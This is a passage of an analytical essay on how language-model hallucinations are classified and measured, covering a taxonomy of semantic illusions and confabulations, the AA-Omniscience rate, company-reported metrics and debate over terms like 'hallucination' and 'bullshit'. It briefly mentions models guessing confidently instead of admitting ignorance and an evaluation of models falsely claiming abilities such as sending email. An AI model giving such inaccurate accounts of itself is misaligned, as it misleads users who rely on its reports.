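Kim and colleagues propose making that check standard. Let c₀ be the original prompt for a question, and let V be a set of other conditions: paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions and different sampling settings. Each question gets one label for each model:

- *No hallucination:* the model is right under c₀.
- *Semantic illusion:* it is wrong under c₀ but right under at least one condition in V.
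- *Expressed uncertainty:* it is never right, and it hedges or declines under at least one condition.
- *Confabulation:* it is never right and never hedges or declines.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

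The test used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The full set of conditions had 30 paraphrases, up to four instructions and five sampling settings, though about ten paraphrases gave mostly the same labels. Adding conditions can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because a right answer still counts once the model has given it. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper limit on how often the model can't produce the correct answer.

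### The effect of allowing "I don't know"

Three of the instructions were to give only an answer. The fourth was to give the most likely answer, but it included the sentence "If uncertain, say: I don't know." Kim and colleagues labelled the errors without the fourth instruction and then with it.

| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
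| Answer only, plus one that allows "I don't know" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Persistent, unhedged errors fell from 36% of the labelled errors to 4%. Of that 32-point drop, 30 points moved to the expressed uncertainty category. The other 2 moved to semantic illusions because the new instruction produced a right answer.

The models and questions were the same both times, so most of the apparent confidence must have come from the instructions. A model told to output only the answer has no permitted way to show doubt. Permission to decline should have made little difference if the model's persistent errors were firmly held misconceptions, but if they were guesses, we would expect it to decline at least some of the time. The result fits guessing much better. It also fits the SimpleQA comparison by Kalai and colleagues, in which GPT-5-mini attempted far more questions when told to guess.

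The drop is probably overstated, though, because a single hedge under any condition removes a question from the hallucination class. If a model wrote "I don't know" at random in 2% of its attempts, it would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of doing so at least once in 50 independent attempts. A question could then count as expressed uncertainty even if the model flatly asserted the same falsehood in the other 49 attempts. To rule this out, we would need to know how often the models declined each question, and how often they declined questions they normally got right.

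The remaining 4% are the best candidates for real misconceptions, since the models never took the chance to decline.

### One right answer among many

The semantic illusion label has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues treat one right answer as a sign that the knowledge is accessible, though they acknowledge that they use "knowledge" loosely. On the questions they labelled as semantic illusions, the median success rate across the 30 paraphrases was only 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four right answers respectively.

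A model with six plausible candidates could do that by picking one at random. It would be right about 17% of the time, so its chance of being right at least once in 30 tries would be 1 − (5/6)³⁰, or 99.6%. Even the invented birthday model could pass. If the true date is one of its 25 candidates and each paraphrase leads to a fresh draw, its chance of hitting that date at least once is 1 − 0.96³⁰, or 71%. The test would then count the birthday as accessible knowledge.

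Kim and colleagues checked whether the paraphrases gave the answer away. On average, the paraphrases made the right answer hardly any more probable, whether the question was classed as a semantic illusion or a confabulation. This rules out hints, but the model could still have answered some paraphrases correctly by luck.

Some semantic illusions must involve more than luck, because a model guessing without any information would almost never produce an obscure surname out of thousands of possibilities. Counting how often each wrong answer appeared would help explain them. If the model gave four right answers and 26 different wrong ones, that would suggest it has some weak information. If the 26 wrong answers were all the same, that would suggest two competing memories.

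*HACK* requires six right answers out of six, so a model is much less likely to pass by luck. If each answer has a 17% chance of being right, the chance of getting all six right is about 1 in 40,000. But *HACK* can miss information that a model retrieves only occasionally, so the two tests err in opposite directions.

### Which errors the existing methods catch

Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. They gave the methods only the original questions, so the paraphrases used for labelling couldn't improve the results.

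The two types of error differed most clearly in how often they were corrected. Without the "I don't know" instruction, methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they tried to fix but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. They also did better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which is a little surprising if confabulations are caused by missing information. Kim and colleagues suggest that these methods often retrieve material that doesn't contain the missing fact.

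The detection results were less clear. When the models had to answer, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. When the labelling included the fourth instruction, they missed 50% of the few remaining confabulations, though this figure is rough because results varied widely between methods. Detectors based on a model's internal activity did best on confabulations, and those based on signs of doubt in its wording did worst, as expected, because a confabulation in this sense contains no such signs.

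The detectors' average score was highest for expressed uncertainty, at 0.61, compared with 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, but the model may still have given an unhedged false answer to the original question. If it did, flagging that answer was correct.

### Whether larger models make the same errors

Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The delusions study included models with up to 72 billion, and its results for larger models were mixed.

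There is some evidence that newer models also get questions wrong when they have the relevant facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) asked models to choose between two candidate answers to questions about scientists. It separately asked for the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that fitted the right one. One Claude configuration gave both facts correctly for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong candidate on 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of errors. These questions require a model to combine two facts, so they are harder than the plain trivia in *HACK*.

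*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the models tested. Answers it classed as hallucinations had an average confidence of 0.84 before reasoning and 0.76 after, higher than answers it classed as "knowledge gaps" or "reasoning failures". On knowledge gaps, the models often began uncertain and became more uncertain after answering. Newer models, too, give some wrong answers with high confidence and others with visible doubt.

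### "Confident" and "confabulation" in each study

The results are hard to combine, because the studies measure different things under the same names.

| Study | What counts as confident | What shows that the model had the answer | What "confabulation" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Samples agree in meaning | Not tested | A wrong answer that varies arbitrarily between samples |
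| Xu and colleagues, on delusions | Belief above the average for right answers | Not tested | Not used |
| Simhi and colleagues, in CHOKE and *HACK* | Certainty above the threshold that best separates right from wrong | Six right answers out of six | Not used |
| Kim and colleagues | No hedge in the wording | One right answer under any condition | Wrong and unhedged under every condition |

The two papers that use "confabulation" share an author, Yarin Gal, but give the word nearly opposite meanings. Kim and colleagues count a common misconception that appears in every sample as a confabulation, while Farquhar and colleagues exclude it. The two senses can still overlap, because Kim and colleagues require only that the model is always wrong, not that it always gives the *same* wrong answer. A model that gives a different false date every time, and never hedges, confabulates in both senses.

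The studies disagree just as much about what counts as "confident." The invented birthday answer is confident by Kim and colleagues' definition and uncertain by Farquhar and colleagues' definition. In the delusions study it could be either, depending on the measure of belief.

### The five cases in each scheme

The table applies each scheme to the five cases, assuming that Xu and colleagues measure belief by agreement across samples.

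| Case | Farquhar and colleagues | Xu and colleagues, on delusions | *HACK*, by Simhi and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birthday | Confabulation | Ordinary hallucination | Informed hedging | Confabulation, unless the model declines or hits the true date once |
| The common misconception | Consistent error, set aside | Delusion | Uninformed guess | Confabulation, unless some condition produces the truth or a hedge |
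| The outdated fact | Consistent error, set aside | Delusion | Uninformed guess | Confabulation, unless the model hedges |
| The misprint | Consistent error, set aside | Delusion | Certainty misalignment, if the model answers "1987" without the report | Confabulation, unless the model questions the report |
| The reworded question | Consistent error if the samples agree, confabulation if they vary | Delusion if the samples agree | Certainty misalignment if certain, hesitation if not | Semantic illusion, or no hallucination |

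The misprint doesn't really fit any of these schemes, because the experiments gave the models no documents to read. Under a literal reading of *HACK*'s test, a model would be at fault for contradicting its own knowledge when it had only followed the user's annual report. Kim and colleagues' test avoids this because its paraphrases must ask for the same thing with the same information, so nobody can remove the report to see whether the answer improves.

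Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, the label for the reworded question depends on which wording comes first. If the original prompt is the wording the model gets wrong, the model then answers the plain question correctly, and the error is labeled a semantic illusion. If the original prompt is the plain question, the model gets it right and the label is "no hallucination", even if it gets every paraphrase wrong.

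## How the label changes the measured error rate

Researchers who sort errors by type ask a model each question many times. Benchmark makers and AI companies more often ask each question once, count the false answers and publish a single percentage, usually called the "hallucination rate". That percentage depends on which false answers they count and what they divide the count by, and either choice can change which model looks better.

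### Four measures for the same answers

Suppose two models take the same 1,000-question test. Model A gets 600 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 100. Model B gets 300 right and 200 wrong, and abstains on 500.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors over all questions | wrong / all | 30% | 20% | B |
| Errors over attempts | wrong / (right + wrong) | 33% | 40% | A |
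| Errors over non-correct responses | wrong / (wrong + abstained) | 75% | 29% | B |
| Net score | 100 × (right − wrong) / all | 30 | 10 | A |

The error rate over all questions is the chance that a question in the set gets a false answer. Calling it the hallucination rate counts every false answer as a hallucination, whatever its cause. In OpenAI's summary of their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call it the "rate of hallucination" and report 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini on SimpleQA.

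Dividing errors by attempts gives the chance that an answer is false once the model has given one. This is the more useful number for a reader who already has an answer. However, a model can get a low error rate by declining most questions. A model that answers one question out of 1,000 and gets it right has an error rate of 0%.

The rate of errors over non-correct responses is how often a model gave a false answer, instead of abstaining, on the questions it didn't get right. People who use it generally want to measure guessing.

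The net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of L points per error, A scores 600 − 300L and B scores 300 − 200L. A is ahead whenever either model scores above 0, which is what a model that never answered would score. B makes fewer errors, so it overtakes A when L is above 3, but both models then score below −300.

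The measures sometimes rank two models the same way. On the SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini does better than o4-mini on all four. The rankings are likely to differ when one model has learned more facts and the other abstains more.

### Narrower definitions of an error

The label can also change the number of errors counted. Suppose 60 of A's 300 errors contain a hedge, such as "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not sure", and 90 of the other 240 repeat a common misconception.

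If a hallucination is any plausible falsehood, as in OpenAI's definition, A's rate is 30%. If we don't count errors that the model suitably hedged, as Yona and colleagues propose, 240 errors remain and the rate is 24%. If we also leave out the misconceptions because the training text supports them, as the HalluLens definition does, 150 errors remain and the rate is 15%. A company could therefore halve its model's reported hallucination rate just by changing the definition.

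Narrowing the definition can also reverse a ranking. Over all questions, B's error rate was 20% and A's was 30%. If only 10 of B's errors were hedged and another 10 were misconceptions, excluding them would lower B's rate to 18%, above A's narrowed rate of 15%.

### The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses errors over non-correct responses in its benchmark AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models answer from memory, without a search tool. Another model then grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted. If c, i, p and a are the numbers of answers in those four groups, then

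accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

A partial answer is accurate but not precise enough. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of "28.0" is incorrect. An answer of "25" is partially correct, so it doesn't count as a hallucination, but it earns no credit for accuracy.

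The first results included a real case like the A and B example. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy was 16% and its hallucination rate was 26%, while Grok 4's were 39% and 64%. Those figures imply that Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and Grok 4 on about 39%. If partial answers are ignored, though, about 58% of Haiku's attempts were wrong, compared with 50% of Grok 4's. Haiku's net score was about −6, and Grok 4's was slightly above zero.

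The prompt tells models to give just the answer, but also that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A model that guesses anyway does what DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. But the prompt leaves little room for a mild hedge, so a bare answer in this test is no evidence that the model would sound as sure in conversation.

The grading rules also exclude some hedged answers from the error count. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model writes that it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader should mark this "not attempted", although Ginet is correct. If all 60 of A's hedged errors had this form, its hallucination rate would be 60% (240/400) instead of 75%.

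Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), describes the rate as how often a model guesses when it "lacks the required knowledge". This assumes that a model lacks the knowledge for every question it fails, which isn't true of the reworded question and fits a common misconception badly. It also treats every right answer as known, so lucky guesses aren't counted as guesses. The test shows whether a model answered or declined, but not whether it had the fact.

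The rate can even rise when a model learns something. Suppose A learns the answers to the 100 questions on which it used to abstain. It now gets 700 right and 300 wrong. It makes no new errors, but its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 100% because no abstentions remain in the denominator.

This can affect a model's overall ranking. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Before learning the 100 answers, model A would get 6 points for accuracy and 1.25 for not hallucinating, or 7.25 in total. Afterwards it would get 7 and 0, a slightly lower total even though it knows more. The net score doesn't have this problem, and would rise from 30 to 40.

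### Current results and the October 2026 revision

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, first on both accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The net score is accuracy minus the share of questions answered falsely, so the model gave false answers to about 12% of questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, or about 57% (12/21).

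The lowest hallucination rates are 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. In September, on the previous version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest rate, 1%. Models this small can't store many facts, so they probably achieved these rates by declining most questions. Declining is useful, but these models would be a poor choice for answering hard questions from memory.

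Consider a hallucination rate of 59%. It means that when the model didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and a partial answer or none 41% of the time. It doesn't mean that 59% of its answers were false. To get the share of all questions answered wrongly, we multiply the rate by the share that the model didn't get right:

wrong / all = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

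A rate of 59% means that about 12% of all questions got a false answer if accuracy is 79%, and about 47% if accuracy is 20%. Neither figure predicts how often the model is wrong in everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and used the results of leading models to check that the test was hard enough.

Reporters sometimes miss this distinction. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If Gemini 4 Carbon did get at least 45% right, it gave a false answer to at most 2.3% of the questions (4.2% × 55%).

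Scores are harder to compare over time because Artificial Analysis replaced the test in October 2026 with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions that had become too easy. It added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or contained errors. It also changed the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable and that most models score lower on the new one.

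Removing easy questions affects some measures much more than others. Suppose 300 of the questions that A got right are dropped from the test, leaving 300 right, 300 wrong and 100 abstentions. Errors over all questions rise from 30% to 43%, errors over attempts rise from 33% to 50%, and the net score falls from 30 to 0. The hallucination rate stays at 75% because it doesn't count right answers. This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the two versions comparable, since new questions and a new grader can also change the rate.

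Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 on the old version, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%. Fable 5.2 had an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 on the new version, which implies a rate of about 57%. Because the versions differ, the 24-point rise in net score doesn't measure the size of the improvement. But the revision lowered most models' scores, so Fable 5.2 is very probably better, and the rise may understate the difference.

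Comparing rates within one version is safer. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Astra therefore abstained or gave partial answers much more often on questions it didn't answer correctly. We can't tell from a newer OpenAI model's rate on version 1.1 alone whether it guesses more or less than Astra did.

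### What AI companies count as a hallucination

OpenAI reports much lower figures for the same two models. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", but doesn't define the measure. Astra's 4.2% matches the figure Voss gives for Gemini 4 Carbon, but the two numbers come from different tests and can't be used to compare the models.

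The published rates also changed on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%, and both later returned to their original values. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's with the original figures and nearly five times with the changed ones. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test setup, but a few points is nearly as large as Astra's entire 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of items.

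OpenAI defined its measures more clearly in the system card for GPT-5.2, a report on the model's abilities and safety. A grading model with web access checked responses to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI then reported the share of *claims* that contained a factual error and the share of *responses* that contained at least one major error. Both measures count factual errors regardless of tone, so a hedged error could still count. Because the grader had web access, an outdated fact can also count as an error, even if the model's training text supported it.

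The unit makes a large difference. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of results for its 2025 models, gives both:

| Model | Claims that were incorrect | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o when errors were counted by claim, but slightly worse when they were counted by response. The improvement from o3 to gpt-5-thinking was 65% by claim and 78% by response, and a headline could have used either figure as the reduction in hallucination.

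Longer answers can lower the error rate per claim but raise the error rate per response. A response with one false claim out of five has an error rate of 20% per claim. If the model adds five true but trivial claims, the rate drops to 10%, although the false claim remains. Counting the responses that contain an error avoids this problem, but it penalizes long answers, which have more opportunities to include one.

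A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used a harder set of conversations, in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these rates should be much higher than in normal use.

The repeat measure may partly separate misconceptions from guesses. Two models that each guessed a birthday at random would rarely give the same one, but two models trained on the same false text might well make the same mistake. OpenAI doesn't draw this distinction, and a repeated error could have other causes, such as a misleading question.

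OpenAI also has a "capability-hallucination" evaluation, which tests for misleading claims about a model's own abilities. A model that falsely tells a user it can send an email would be hallucinating in this sense, which has little to do with whether it knows facts such as a person's birthday.

Anthropic instead tests factual hallucinations separately from input hallucinations, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It also tests whether the model resists false premises and pressure to give in. The summary describes truthfulness as asserting only what the model believes to be true, and puts "not guessing when confidence is low" under calibration. By those definitions, a model that repeats a misconception it believes is still truthful and the birthday answers are failures of calibration, but an error rate based on facts alone would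 count both as errors.

Some tests check a model's summary against the source document. Voss cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that lists hallucination rates for simple summaries of 7% for GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Voss calls these "the easy cases" and compares them with much higher rates on open questions. But the summary tests measure a different kind of error, since a summary that repeats a misprint in the document would pass.

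Artificial Analysis applies a strict version of this standard in its legal test, Harvey LAB-AA. Three grading models compare the finished work with the source documents, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule is reasonable for a legal brief, where one invented case can ruin the whole document, but it would be far too strict for a list of restaurant suggestions.

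### Errors and certainty

None of these rates measures how certain a model was. A model with a hallucination rate of 59% would have the same rate whether it gave each wrong answer a token probability of 5% or 95%, so readers can't tell from the rate whether the model was mostly guessing or mostly misinformed.

A *calibration curve* shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident, which an overall error rate does not show. To draw one, researchers record the model's confidence in each answer, group answers with similar confidence, and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence.

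A simpler option is to report errors above a confidence cutoff. Suppose models A and B also state their confidence in every answer, and we look only at answers with a stated confidence of at least 90%:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 90% confidence or more | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong answers among them | 40 | 60 |
| Share of these answers that are wrong | 8% | 30% |
| High-confidence errors over all 1,000 questions | 4% | 6% |

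B's high confidence is much less reliable than A's, although B looks more cautious because it makes fewer errors overall and abstains five times as often. Someone who planned to check only the doubtful answers would be better off with A. Assuming an average confidence of 94% in the high-confidence group, A would make about 30 errors there and B about 12 if both were calibrated.

The data for such a report are not hard to collect. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The test's standard prompt tells the model to give a confidence score with each answer. Artificial Analysis uses that prompt for a newer version, HLE-Diamond, but reports only accuracy for the test.

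A report that uses a confidence cutoff has to name the kind of confidence it measures, because different kinds can give different values for the same answer. A model that never states a confidence above 89% would also have no high-confidence errors, but publishing the number of answers above the cutoff would show that it had none to get wrong. Even a well-designed cutoff can't separate a common misconception from a high-confidence error with another cause.

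### The case for a simple error rate

Given these complications, there is a good case for reporting errors as a share of all questions and calling the result an error rate. Calculating it takes only a set of questions, an answer key and a way to grade the answers, so researchers don't have to decide what the model knew, what its training text contained, or whether a hedge was appropriate. Even if they disagree about whether models have beliefs, they can still agree that model A was wrong on 300 questions.

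A simple rate is also harder to improve by changing a definition. To lower A's rate from 30% to 15%, a company would have to make the model give fewer false answers, rather than relabel half of them. And a false answer misleads the people who act on it whether the model was guessing or repeating a myth.

The main objection is that a model can get an error rate of 0% by never answering, so the rate should appear next to the share of right answers. Those two numbers are enough to calculate the other measures in the A and B example. A got 60% right and 30% wrong, so it abstained on 10%, a third of its attempts were wrong, its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula is 75%, and its net score is 30. A hallucination rate of 75% is compatible with almost any accuracy, so the two original numbers can't be calculated from it alone.

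A second objection is that a total doesn't show developers which remedy a model needs, as Bang and colleagues pointed out. This is a reason to add detail to the total rather than replace it. A company could report that, of A's 300 errors, 60 were hedged, 90 repeated misconceptions and 40 came with a stated confidence of at least 90%, and note where the groups overlap. Readers who disagreed with how the company sorted the errors could still use the total error rate of 30%.

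## Which words to use for false answers

A company can publish an error rate without classifying the errors, but a journalist, judge or user who describes a false answer has to choose a word for it. Each of the usual words suggests something different about what caused the error, who is to blame and how to fix it.

| Word | Cause it suggests | Who seems to be at fault | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
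| Hallucination | The model perceives something that isn't there | Nobody, as with a symptom | Put the model in touch with real sources |
| Confabulation | The model fills a gap in its memory | Nobody, since it means no harm | Supply the missing fact |
| Fabrication | The model invents something | Whoever invented it | Check that the thing exists |
| Bullshit | Indifference to truth | The speaker, or its designers | Train for truth, or don't ask it for facts |
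| Guess | Too little support for an answer | Whoever rewards guessing | Reward abstention |
| Lie | An intention to deceive | The liar | Train for honesty |
| Error | None in particular | Nobody in particular | None until someone finds the cause |

"Guess" and "lie" make fairly definite claims about the model's certainty and intentions. Most of the dispute is about the other words.

### Hallucination

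Nearly everyone uses "hallucination", so readers know roughly what happened. Critics usually complain that it compares a model to a person who sees things that aren't there. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives the example of Macbeth, who sees a dagger floating towards him. A model that writes a false birthday hasn't seen anything. Zimmer (2024), in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*, quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects that the word suggests models have perceptions and experiences, and that it makes light of a serious mental health symptom. AuntMinnie's *Does ChatGPT really hallucinate?* reports a similar complaint in medicine, where one participant in an exchange of letters called the word stigmatizing and wanted to abandon it.

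Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking claims online, objects on practical grounds that "hallucination" has become "nearly worthless" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The word used to describe claims that a model made up, but people now apply it to any error or imperfect summary. In one of Caulfield's examples, a chatbot's first answers were wrong because they correctly summarized false content on the web. Asking for the evidence for and against the claim helped because it prompted the model to look further. An instruction not to make things up would not have addressed the problem.

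The word's history is messier than Caulfield suggests, since Maynez and colleagues' 2020 definition already covered summaries that garbled their source. But the complaint about current usage is fair. One 2023 definition collected in *AI Hallucinations* includes plagiarism, even though a plagiarized sentence can be true. A single answer can also go wrong in several ways. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), someone asked the chatbot LeChat about refunds for delayed buses. LeChat relied on rules for flights and also gave a wrong number for the bus company. The first problem was a failure to answer the question asked and the second was a false detail, but "it hallucinated" doesn't distinguish between them.

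### Confabulation and fabrication

In psychology, people confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with something false and believe it. Supporters of the word like that it doesn't imply an intention to deceive. Kim and colleagues use the clinical sense, in which patients with brain damage confidently tell false stories to fill gaps in what they know.

That comparison suits the birthday quite well but not the common misconception, because there the model has learned plenty about the subject and some of it is false. Kim and colleagues also offer absent or inaccessible memory only as a hypothesis about why some errors persist, so calling those errors "confabulations" assumes the hypothesis is true. Farquhar and colleagues use the word in a nearly opposite sense, so anyone who uses it has to say whose sense they mean.

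"Fabrication" works best for things that don't exist, such as an invented court case or journal article. Anyone can check whether an article exists without knowing how the model produced the reference. KMWorld's *On Chat AI and BS* rejects the word because a model fabricates its true answers in the same way. But a "fabricated reference" can simply mean a reference to a paper that nobody wrote, and a reference to a real paper isn't fabricated in that sense, however the model produced it. A better objection is that the word suggests dishonesty, as in "a fabricated alibi". It also doesn't fit the mistaken claim about the ambulance, which people had made up before any model repeated it.

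### Bullshit

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense of the word. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, like a student who wants to sound as though he has done the reading, whereas a liar cares what the truth is because he wants to lead people away from it. The three philosophers argue that language models are indifferent to truth because developers build them to produce convincing text, not to represent the world.

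They distinguish "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims. They are confident that language models produce the soft kind and more tentative about the hard kind. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) had already suggested that the intention could belong to the designers, so that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress people without taking care over truth.

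Frankfurt's own definition allows bullshit to be true. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he writes that "bullshit need not be false". If everything a model writes is bullshit, then so is "Paris is the capital of France", and the word can't explain why "Her birthday is 3 July" was wrong. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would accept that the sentence about Paris is bullshit, because they think a model's true statements are only accidentally true, according to the summary of their view in LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)*.

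Undark's word "accidentally" is hard to reconcile with how often current models are right. Claude Fable 5.2 answered most of AA-Omniscience's expert-level questions correctly from memory, which a student who hadn't done the reading couldn't do by bluffing. The premise about design is also out of date. It fits base models, but post-training often rewards true answers. Undark's description would still apply to a developer who graded answers only on how impressive they sounded.

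A simpler problem with the soft version is that indifference to truth isn't enough to justify the word "bullshit". A kettle is indifferent to truth too, but nobody accuses it of bullshit, because the accusation is aimed at speakers who ought to care. So the word fits only if the model counts as a speaker or its designer was careless. Where there is evidence of careless design, describing what the designer did would be clearer.

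### Whether the same process produces true and false answers

Much of the case for "bullshit" rests on the claim that nothing special happens when a model errs, but that claim also appears without the word. KMWorld uses it to defend "hallucination", writing that models "usually hallucinate a correct response". An essay in The New York Review of Books uses it to criticize "hallucination" for suggesting a mostly factual system that occasionally malfunctions. The essay argues that a model's text is always untethered to reality and is accurate only to the extent that the human writing behind it was accurate.

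The sampling loop runs the same way whether the result is "Paris" or a false birthday, so a false answer needn't involve a malfunction, and looking for a broken part may be a waste of time. It also means that true and false answers can look alike, so readers shouldn't expect the style to change when an answer is false.

True and false answers can still differ inside the model. The same loop can output an answer with a probability of 95% or one with a probability of 4%. Semantic entropy picks out wrong answers better than chance, so something must distinguish at least some of them from correct ones. A familiar name can also wrongly switch off Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal, which is a fairly specific fault that doesn't occur every time the model answers.

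The argument would also lead to a false conclusion about people. The same eyes and brain produce accurate sight and optical illusions, but psychologists can still explain what is distinctive about an illusion. Text written by people who observed the world also connects a model to the world, though indirectly, as the bushfire experiment showed.

KMWorld also compares a language model to someone who answers a true-or-false test by flipping a coin. It would be silly to ask how this person got an easy question wrong, which is a good reason not to treat a guess as a lapse of competence. But the answer is still wrong, and the teacher can mark it wrong without knowing how the student chose it.

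### Pantsar and Fabry's case against mental metaphors

The philosophers Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" fail as metaphors for related reasons. They start from the theory that a metaphor explains something unfamiliar by mapping a familiar subject onto it. A metaphor can fail because the two subjects are too different ("Snakes are just big worms"), because no workable mapping connects them ("Mathematics is poetry"), or because the supposedly familiar subject is itself unclear ("life is hell").

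Critics of the word "hallucination" give three reasons not to use it for a chatbot's false answers. First, researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. Second, only something with conscious perceptions can hallucinate, and there is no evidence that chatbots have them. Third, hallucinating is a way of perceiving, whereas writing a sentence is an action.

"Confabulation" is just as hard to define. Even if we restrict it to false memories, it doesn't fit chatbots, because the relevant definition concerns events in a person's own past, and a chatbot has no such past. People also confabulate partly to make sense of their own lives, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this. "Bullshit" doesn't fit either, because it implies a speaker who hides an agenda, and a chatbot has no agenda. Saying that it acts *as if* it had one ascribes an intention to it without showing that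 it has one. If the intention belongs to the developers, the word describes them and not the output.

These arguments show that the metaphors are inexact, but useful metaphors often are. Pantsar and Fabry cite "I'm a little rusty today" as an informative remark, although people don't rust. So a difference in kind isn't enough to make a metaphor fail. It matters more whether readers will take it literally. Readers know that a person isn't literally rusty, but many are less sure whether a chatbot perceives or intends anything, as Pantsar and Fabry point out. That makes mental metaphors riskier here than elsewhere.

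### Error, irregularity and undesirable output

Pantsar and Fabry prefer words like "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" and "wrong". In Northeastern University's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'?*, Fayyad makes a similar case by comparing chatbots to economic forecasting models. Forecasters expect errors and allow for them, and they don't attribute a state of mind to the forecast.

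Pantsar and Fabry hesitate to use "error" because in software development the word usually means a flaw in how someone built the program. They think a system designed to be right most of the time may have no such flaw when it is sometimes wrong. They suggest "issue", which is vaguer and could also describe a page that loads slowly. "Factual error" seems safe enough, because it describes the answer and leaves open whether the program has a defect. A weather forecast, for example, can contain a factual error even though the software ran correctly.

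United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* uses the term "prediction error". This term is less safe, because a model that repeats a common misconception may have predicted its training text well.

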